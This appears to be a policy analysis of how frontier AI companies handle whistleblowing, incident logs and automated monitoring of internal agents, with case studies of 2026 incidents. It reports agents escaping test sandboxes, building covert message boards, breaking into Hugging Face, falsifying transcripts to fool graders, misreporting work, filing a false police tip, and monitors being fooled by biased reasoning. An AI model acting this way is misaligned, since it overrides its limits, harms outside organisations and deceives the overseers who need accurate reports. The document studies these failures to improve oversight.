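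OpenAI's policy lets staff report to outside authorities, including California's attorney general, without telling the company. It still forbids disclosing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. An employee who wants to warn the public about a model's hidden weakness therefore has to work out, probably with a lawyer, how much they can say without making an unprotected disclosure of trade secrets.

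Anthropic published its own policy on noncompliance reports in December 2025. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the campaign group AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative), staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Reports about him go to Anthropic's president. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to train and release models, so an employee who thinks one of those decisions broke the policy would be reporting it to someone who had approved it. NASA had no such stake in pilots' reports. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

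California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. Developers may not punish or silence employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever uses it monthly updates, and brief their directors every quarter.

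These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. Nearly everything in an incident log would also fall far below the catastrophic threshold, so a company that wants employees to report near misses has to promise them protection itself.

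The same law may discourage developers from being candid about compliance. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, and it is unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic did not face this penalty when it listed its four shortfalls in 2024. A company lawyer today might advise against publishing such a list, or against making commitments precise enough to break.

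### What outside ratings can measure

AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their reporting channels. A company reaches the first level by publishing its policy and the second by publishing how much people use the channel and what happens to their reports. In December 2025, only two of six major companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reached the first level. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. None of the six had reached the second level, though AIWI notes that Anthropic had informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. AIWI stresses that the levels don't measure the quality of a policy or the company's record of retaliation.

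AIWI suggests judging whether a channel works by tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. A rising anonymous share can suggest falling trust, but it can also occur when more people are willing to give their names. If a company receives ten reports in one year, three of them anonymous, and 20 the next year, ten of them anonymous, the anonymous share rises from 30% to 50% while the number of named reports rises from seven to ten.

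AIWI also cites figures from the US financial regulator, the SEC, to show why internal channels need scrutiny. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but so had 95% of the people in documented cases of retaliation. These percentages describe different groups, so they don't measure the risk of reporting internally. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a company can hardly retaliate against someone whose report it doesn't know about. Still, the figures are a good reason to let whistleblowers stay anonymous and to check on them after a case closes.

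Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that combined the best practice of all 12 would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting commitments their competitors have already made. But the scores depend on what the documents commit to, so a hotline that everyone fears to use could earn the same marks as one that people trust. Neither rating involved asking staff which kind they had.

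### Accusations and ordinary failures

A channel for accusing the company of wrongdoing needs different rules from a log of ordinary failures, even when the same event could be recorded in both.

| | Log of ordinary failures | Channel for accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical report | A test machine was connected to the internet by mistake | A manager told the team to leave the incident out of the log |
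| Reporter's name | Usually known, so that investigators can ask questions | Hidden if the reporter wishes |
| First reader | The safety team | Someone with no stake in the decision, such as a compliance officer or an independent director |
| Later readers | Anyone who could learn from it | As few people as possible |
| Result | A fix, and a count that the company can track | A finding about whether someone broke a rule, and protection for the reporter |

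If a company has only a hotline, engineers will rarely use it for small failures, because calling it feels like accusing a colleague. The few reports they make will be confidential, so other teams won't learn from them, and the company won't have a useful count of near misses. OpenAI's policy of January 2026 leaves most safety concerns to ordinary discussion, which may solve a problem without leaving a record of it. The company didn't announce a dedicated process for flagging model misbehaviour until September.

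If a company has only a log, the people who run the log can grade a serious event as minor or close it early, and the person who reported it has nowhere else to report it. Accusations will normally be few, so their number is of little use as a safety metric, but a single accusation may reveal that the other metrics are false.

The two systems should be connected. Suppose an engineer logs that an agent used a colleague's password, and the team leader marks the event as harmless. The engineer should be able to ask someone outside the team to review the severity without accusing the team leader of anything. If the reviewer finds that the team leader downgraded five similar events just before a release, compliance should handle the matter. The original entry should stay in the log because the password problem still needs fixing.

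## Automated monitoring of AI agents inside the companies in 2026

Agents now produce far more text than people can read, so a company that relied only on hotlines and report forms would miss most of their failures. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 6,390 transcripts from the institute's safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At an hour per transcript, one person working full-time would need more than three years to read them all. OpenAI's internal coding agents produced tens of millions of transcripts in five months.

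Companies used other models to read their agents' sessions. Before a reasoning model answers or acts, it writes out its reasoning in a text called the chain of thought. OpenAI found in 2025 that models often wrote there that they intended to cheat on a task, and that a second model could read the text and flag these cases. A company could therefore use a model to check every session and have people review only the most serious ones.

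### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use, an account summarised in Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026). OpenAI started with these agents because they can reach internal systems and read the code of their own safeguards. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort. It reads all the messages in a session, the agent's chain of thought, and every tool call and its result, then compares what the agent did with what the employee wanted and with the company's security rules. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of the interaction. If something looks wrong, the system alerts OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams, and people investigate.

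Over about five months, roughly 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert. Many of these came from staff who were provoking the agents as a test, according to IT Brief UK. No conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as an agent carrying out a coherent plan to deceive the company. If the monitor processed 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert.

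Milder misbehaviour was more frequent. OpenAI classed three kinds as common: working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding doubts from the user. "Common" meant that each appeared in less than 1% of traffic. If one of these occurred in 0.1% of 20 million sessions, there would still be 20,000 cases. Macrae's advice on patient falls, which is to count them and save investigations for the serious or surprising ones, fits these cases well. OpenAI learned from some of them that a developer's standing instructions to an agent had inadvertently encouraged it to look for ways around a block. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and the behaviour became less frequent but did not stop.

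Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. This traffic could still include thousands of sessions, and an engineer who builds a custom setup may also have given the agent unusual permissions.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. The number of employee reports matters too. If there were 20 and the monitor flagged them all, it could still be missing up to 14% of the events that employees notice, at 95% confidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in real use. In one test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to secretly sabotage OpenAI's code,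 but the company described the test as unrealistically easy.

### Pausing a model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when some employees began using the model, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

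In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions for participants to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then submitted its results to the website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method, so a monitor that reviewed the session half an hour after it ended would have been too late to prevent this.

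In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking actions one at a time was not enough. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour either.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session in real time and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the agent may continue. The user knows the task best and can spot a false alarm quickly, but also wants the task finished. A company that copies this arrangement should log both the pause and the user's decision so someone else can check them.

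To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent ran a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. The low severity rating may be right, since the damage would have been limited to one machine, but a log that recorded only harm would have omitted this near miss. In another, the agent tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines and failed. A low rating is harder to defend here, because success would have crossed a boundary between users.

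OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The replay is weaker evidence than it seems because it tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not necessarily repeat them.

### A training mistake that no transcript would show

Monitors depend on candid chains of thought, and training can make them less candid. During training, automated graders score a model's attempts at practice tasks. A grader that can read the chain of thought may give an attempt a lower score if the chain of thought mentions cheating. The model may then learn to cheat without mentioning it.

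In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given graders access to the chain of thought during some training of recent models. It found the mistake by building an automatic scanner and running it on past training runs. OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which wrote *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI uses as its monitor, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

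This was a failure of procedure that did not require any model to misbehave. A monitor that reads agents' sessions would not find it, because the fault was in how the company had set up the training. An incident log therefore needs to cover failures in staff procedures as well as incidents involving agents. A useful precaution metric would be the share of training runs that the scanner checks before they start.

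OpenAI looked for damage in two ways. It compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not, and it tracked a score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Neither showed a substantial effect. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had raised. The remaining concern is about statements too rare to affect an average. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those, the penalty would apply to just 15 in every million attempts, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewers tentatively put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at 3%.

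Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second such incident. A repeated incident is a good reason to ask what happened to the follow-up actions from the first.

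### Anthropic's figures and the cost of monitoring

In September Anthropic published figures on its own agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. An offline monitor reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

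Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives the offline monitor's flag rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags staged attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters. Because so few flagged transcripts reach people, the filters could matter more than the monitor.

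Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports that in one week in July, about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research by AI agents. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

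The same percentages can't be used to work out what monitoring costs. Scripps News describes them as spending on safety monitoring, but Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment research, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluations among the work they cover. As a rough guide, Apollo Research, which sells a monitor, says in *Announcing Watcher Live* that the cheaper version adds 1% to 3% to an agent's cost and catches 88.4% of severe failures on the company's own dataset.

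OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. Spending and staff time are both inputs, and a company could increase either without catching any more incidents.

### Five metrics for a monitor

The companies' accounts contain most of what is needed to judge a monitor, though neither company has published all of it.

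| Metric | Definition | What the companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of sessions or actions that a monitor checks | OpenAI: more than 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic. Anthropic: every action by agents on its main internal platform |
| Flag rate | Flagged sessions ÷ monitored sessions | Anthropic: one to two transcripts per 1,000 in offline review |
| Confirmed rate | Flags that reviewers judge to be real ÷ flags they review | OpenAI: many of its roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate tests |
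| Time to review | Time from the event to a person's decision | OpenAI: an automatic severity level within 30 minutes |
| Missed events | Real events that the monitor did not flag | OpenAI: no confident estimate yet |

Developers should measure time to review from when the event happens. If an agent breaks a rule in the first hour of a two-day session and the monitor waits for the session to end, a developer that counts from the end of the session can meet a 30-minute target with a review that comes almost two days late. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. As with repair times, the share of serious events that a person reviews within an hour is a better guide than the average delay.

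Reviewers can also make mistakes. GovAI recommends that companies publish how many staged attacks reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions in a month and 100 of them contain a serious event. Its monitor catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions.

real events flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

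false flags = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

confirmed rate = 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

Reviewing the 1,090 flags takes about 270 hours at 15 minutes each. Eleven out of twelve flags are false, even though the monitor clears 99.9% of harmless sessions, because there are about 10,000 harmless sessions for every serious event. After dismissing so many false flags, a reviewer may well skim a real one.

Catching more events would barely help with this problem. If the monitor caught 99 of the 100 events, the confirmed rate would rise only to 9%. Reducing false flags to 0.01% of harmless sessions would raise the confirmed rate to 47% and cut review time to about 48 hours.

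A company can get a similar result by having a second model filter the flags, but it will lose some real events. If the filter passes 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 186 flags, 46% of them true. The two models together would catch about 86 of the 100 events, so a company that published only the first monitor's 90% would overstate the share of events that reach its reviewers.

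The confirmed rate also depends on how often agents misbehave. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. Severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission appeared in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection and 0.0% of sessions from Transluce's own agents. If 1.9% of the million sessions in the example contained a serious event, the confirmed rate would be about 95% without any improvement to the monitor. Two companies' confirmed rates therefore can't show which has the better monitor.

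A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per session. Apollo Research reports that its monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. If an agent made 100 harmless tool calls in a session and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of such calls, it would flag about one harmless session in ten, assuming that its errors are independent.

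### Searching for missed events

In the example, the monitor leaves 998,910 sessions unflagged, and ten of them contain a serious event. The company doesn't know this. Suppose its staff read 3,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random and find nothing. When a sample contains no events, the highest rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the sample size:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

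0.1% × 998,910 ≈ 1,000 missed events

The company has spent 750 hours on the sample, almost three times as long as it spent on the flags, and still can't rule out 1,000 missed events. The sample had only a 3% chance of including any of the ten. To rule out more than ten missed events, staff would have to read about 300,000 sessions.

Random samples are much better at finding common failures. If agents misreported their work in 0.5% of the unflagged sessions, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 cases.

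To measure how often a monitor catches rare events, the company has to stage them. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 staged events, its true detection rate for events of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. GovAI warns that such estimates are informative only if the staged attacks resemble real ones. Staff could also read the unflagged sessions in which a missed event would do the most damage, such as those of agents that can change training code. This would probably find more problems than reading a random sample, but the company couldn't use it to estimate the total number of problems across all sessions.

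### Staff privacy and staff reports

A transcript of an agent's work is also a record of the employee who used it. Someone might paste in a colleague's salary or ask the agent to help draft a complaint about a manager. If an employee uses an agent to write up a safety concern, the company's security team may see it before the employee has decided whether to report it. According to Shapiro, OpenAI says its monitor flags problems to people only in narrowly scoped ways, and the company plans more privacy controls. Companies can also use work records for purposes other than safety. Mint reports that Anthropic examined internal documentation, including Slack messages, to measure how much of its research Claude performs.

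A company can reduce the intrusion on staff by showing reviewers only the flagged part of a session at first and recording each time someone opens the rest. Deleting old transcripts also protects staff, but it limits later searches like the one Anthropic carried out in July. The company could keep transcripts from its riskiest tests for longer and delete those of ordinary office work sooner.

Monitoring also needs a rule about what managers may do with the flags. OpenAI traced some misbehaviour to a developer's instructions, so managers can easily use a flag on an agent as evidence against a person. If flags affect performance assessments, engineers, especially those with something to hide, have a reason to move their work to the custom setups that the monitor doesn't cover.

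Some people may stop reporting problems once a monitor is running because they assume it has already detected them. Managers may also decide that staff reports are redundant, especially after hearing that the monitor flagged everything employees reported. Both effects are plausible but unmeasured. Losing staff reports would remove one of the few independent checks on what the monitor misses. People can also report things that never appear in an agent's transcript, such as a tester's unease about a new model or a mistake in a training setup.

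A company can find out whether this is happening by introducing its monitor in stages. It could start with a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare staff reports per thousand sessions between the two halves. Reports are few, so only a large drop would be distinguishable from chance. In the meantime, the safety team could tell each person who files a report whether the monitor also caught the problem, so that staff learn how often it misses problems they report.

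## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the companies' records

Three times between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff or security tools detected the company's agents doing things nobody had asked for. The agents later broke into Hugging Face. Detection had worked at least in part, but news of a detected event can still fail to reach anyone who would act on it. In other cases that year, at OpenAI and its competitors, the process failed at different steps between an event and the people who needed to know about it.

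### Classification: more than an outage

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The agents had no direct internet access during much of their training and testing, but they could fetch software packages from an internal repository called Artifactory. From 12 May they used the repository to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had found a way to reach the internet through it.

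| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no follow-up |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
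| 5 July | The repository had crashed under the agents' activity; responders found an administrator account that no one had authorised | They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The responders did well in early July by the usual standards of a security team. They preserved the repository's storage, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. But they were focused on repairing the repository, and rebuilding it cleared the agents' message board only as a side effect. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with agents that had the same habits. Agents reached the internet again within 47 hours of the new repository going online and started a new message board within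 63 hours. On 11 July, six days after staff opened the security incident, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The July event was therefore in a log, and a count of logged incidents would have included it. The mistake was to treat it only as an outage and a security fault, when it was also a control incident. A company can guard against this by adding questions to its security form about whether an AI agent took the action and whether anyone had told it to. If an agent acted without being told to, someone who understands the models should read the entry before the agents run again.

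The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board, although on-call responders had found it eight days earlier. If both teams had used one searchable log, a search for "Artifactory" would have returned the June entry. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how serious this lapse was. The technical report says the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says some of them "should have".

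Outsiders checked only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm working on its response, validated the key findings of OpenAI's own investigation.

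Wijk and colleagues also found that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small and meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may concern different copies of the record. Either way, investigators should compare a transcript with something the agent can't write to, such as the network's log of connections.

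OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied closely, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, had not led staff to stop the test. A new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. They must now pause the activity after an alert of the most severe kind unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, they would have paused the June test if someone had graded the alert as that severe.

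### Escalation: the German wiki

While some agents were leaving notes in the repository, others were leaving similar notes on a public website. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes this activity, which outside researchers reconstructed from the edit history of a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years. From 24 May, agents added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, mostly to share answers to timed research tasks. They left about 1,000 more on other sites. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages, and backup copies appeared in response.

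On 21 June someone on OpenAI's office network in San Francisco browsed the wiki, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. It looks as if an employee found the problem and somebody quickly stopped it. But OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until 5 September, 76 days after that visit and one day after the researchers published their findings.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour its developers did not intend, largely as a topic for its research publications. It said the Hugging Face breach went through the normal incident process because it had affected two companies'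 security. A spokesperson added that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

Reuters and OpenAI disagree mainly about why the company stayed silent, and outsiders can't settle that. A log entry from June recording who decided against disclosure and why could have helped. If OpenAI's explanation is right, such an entry would have supported it far better than a statement made after the story broke.

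OpenAI's distinction has some merit, since nobody broke into the wiki and few people used it. The Next Web points out that the EU code's reporting deadlines don't clearly apply to a dormant site full of agents' posts. But a research publication describes a kind of behaviour, often months later, and the moderator would not have learned from it whose agents were filling the site. A company may learn about its models from such an event, but someone also has to consider whether anyone outside needs to be told.

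Keeping the wiki episode within research also had a drawback inside the company. By the end of June, OpenAI staff had seen agents improvise a message board in the repository and had probably seen them do so on a public wiki. Someone who read about both would have had reason to suspect a general tendency in the models rather than a weakness in one piece of software, and might have questioned whether rebuilding the repository was enough. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, and separate teams may have held the two pieces of evidence, but one of the main purposes of a shared log is to bring such evidence together.

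### Search: the batch Anthropic's scan missed

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the first incidents until the company looked for them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it notified the three organisations affected. The two it was able to reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, so a developer that waited for victims to complain would have learned nothing from them.

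The fast search was incomplete. Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it had relied on to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the missing runs came to light in August, when Anthropic was compiling material for an independent investigation by METR. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, which was earlier than the other three.

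Anthropic said the 141,006 runs it searched in July were the ones in which Claude could have obtained internet access. That search missed a batch of such runs, so the rate of 43 harmful runs per million, calculated from the July figures, covers only part of the relevant tests. The fourth incident brings the number of harmful runs to seven, but the rate can't be updated because Anthropic has not said how many runs the missing batch contained. If staff had listed each test run when it took place, with its contractor and network settings, the search could have started from a complete list.

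Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search found all four incidents again, but this is only moderately reassuring. The people who designed the search knew what the four incidents looked like, so it was not independent of what Anthropic already knew. Even for an independent search, finding four out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%. Planted test cases would give a better estimate, as they do for monitors. The result also covers only severe incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed several less serious ones, including a false tip to the police.

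Anthropic changed its mind about the cause as well. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, the company concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. An incident log should therefore mark early explanations as provisional and keep the original versions when someone revises them. Otherwise, a chart of incidents by cause will mix first guesses with the findings of finished investigations.

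The same biased reasoning can fool a monitor. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the three July cases, and they missed one, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A network log would have been stronger evidence, because it would have shown a machine that was supposed to be offline sending traffic to the internet. Each harmful run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone who checked the traffic every few hours could have interrupted it.

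It is unclear whether anyone was supposed to check. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. They complained that the company had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone had seen unusual traffic before 23 July.

In the January incident, a simple automatic check could also have caught the model trying to abandon its task. According to SecurityWeek, the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from quitting. It then broke into a real system and stopped only when its computing budget ran out. An agent that repeatedly tries to give up usually has a broken task, so logging these attempts would be useful even when no harm follows.

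### Delay: from the event to the phone call

Several developers took months to find incidents or to tell the people affected. Dashes in the table mark dates missing from the accounts of these cases.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
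| OpenAI: German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Probably by 21 June | The public on 5 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Probably 18 June | Probably 11 August | Australia after 84 days, so about 10 September |
| Anthropic: three test incidents | From April | 24 July | The organisations from 27 July |
| Anthropic: fourth test incident | January | August | – |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | The police on 7 October |
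| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | – | The public in October |
| Google: three companies | May | – | Confirmed after about four months |
| Meta: real systems reached during tests | – | – | The public, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack |

TechRadar reports the 84-day delay in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but doesn't give the dates. Bouke gives dates for an intrusion on an Australian statistics portal, which appears to be the same event. If so, OpenAI took 54 days to detect the intrusion and another 30 to tell the Australian authorities.

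The delay over the police tip was divided differently. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. A company that wants to shorten such delays needs to measure the time to discovery and the time to notification separately, because they have different remedies. Better monitoring would have done the most to shorten the delay in Philadelphia, but in Australia it would still have left a month in which OpenAI knew and the authorities did not. Shortening the time to notification requires a named person who decides whom to notify, and a deadline for doing so.

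The police tip also shows how a log that includes only broken rules can miss an event. Anthropic had asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". If that is right, the model arguably broke none of the rules it had been given. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, and Anthropic described the practical effects as minimal, but the police called the delay unacceptable. A log should also include behaviour that surprised somebody, even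 if it broke no rule.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them. Without a detection date, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic noticed the May applications at the time and its fix failed, or whether nobody looked at what the model was doing for about three months. A company would respond to these two failures quite differently, so a public incident report should always give the date of detection.

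Less is known about Google and Meta. The opinion piece in TechRadar criticises Google for taking about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions only that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Without dates, we cannot tell which step failed in either case.

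Evidence can also be lost when victims are notified late. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep access logs for 90 days. An organisation that learned of an intrusion after 84 days would have six days left to save its logs, and one that learned after four months would probably have lost them. The developer's transcripts might still exist, but they show only what the agent did and saw. Investigators need the victim's logs to find out what happened to the systems the agent reached.

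The known detection delays probably understate the typical delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. A company that starts searching old transcripts will find older incidents, so its average detection delay will rise for a while even though its monitoring is improving. The company should therefore report incidents found by live monitoring separately from those found in old records.

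### Missing precautions or unexpected abilities?

Neglect of ordinary security is the simplest explanation for most of these cases. Anthropic believes that none of its four test incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. In the first three, Claude got into real systems by basic means such as weak passwords. One more line in the instructions might have prevented the false police tip. OpenAI had given many research jobs the same repository password, so agents could easily leave each other notes. It also ran its tests without the safeguards it applies for customers. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and tools used in ChatGPT, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

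The other explanation is that the models had become more capable than the companies expected. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining flaws in the repository software that its maker didn't know about. When responders closed one route in early July, agents found another within two days. Unexpected ability also helps explain why the ordinary gaps went unnoticed for so long. An open internet connection does little harm in a test of a model that can't do much with it, so nobody has a strong reason to check for one.

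Missing precautions explain more of the cases than unexpected ability does. They are enough to explain Anthropic's four test incidents and the police tip, and probably the visa forms. The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence for unexpected ability, although staff had found and recorded the agents' takeover of the repository before the breach. But it is easy to call a precaution ordinary once someone has identified the gap, and the companies' security teams presumably did not think they were leaving out anything basic.

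If ordinary precautions are the main problem, a company should begin with a list of its test environments and a connection check before each run. It should also keep network logs and name someone to read them. The first safety metric would be the share of runs that passed the check. The team that runs evaluations can start this within days, and nobody has to judge what an agent intended.

If the main problem is that models keep doing things nobody expected, a checklist will miss the next incident because it covers only failures someone has already thought of. The company should then start by asking every team to report surprising behaviour by agents, however harmless it looks, to one group that can stop a run. The first metric would be the time from when someone notices a problem to when a person with that authority sees it. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident still did not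 know about the message board at least five weeks after the observation in late May.

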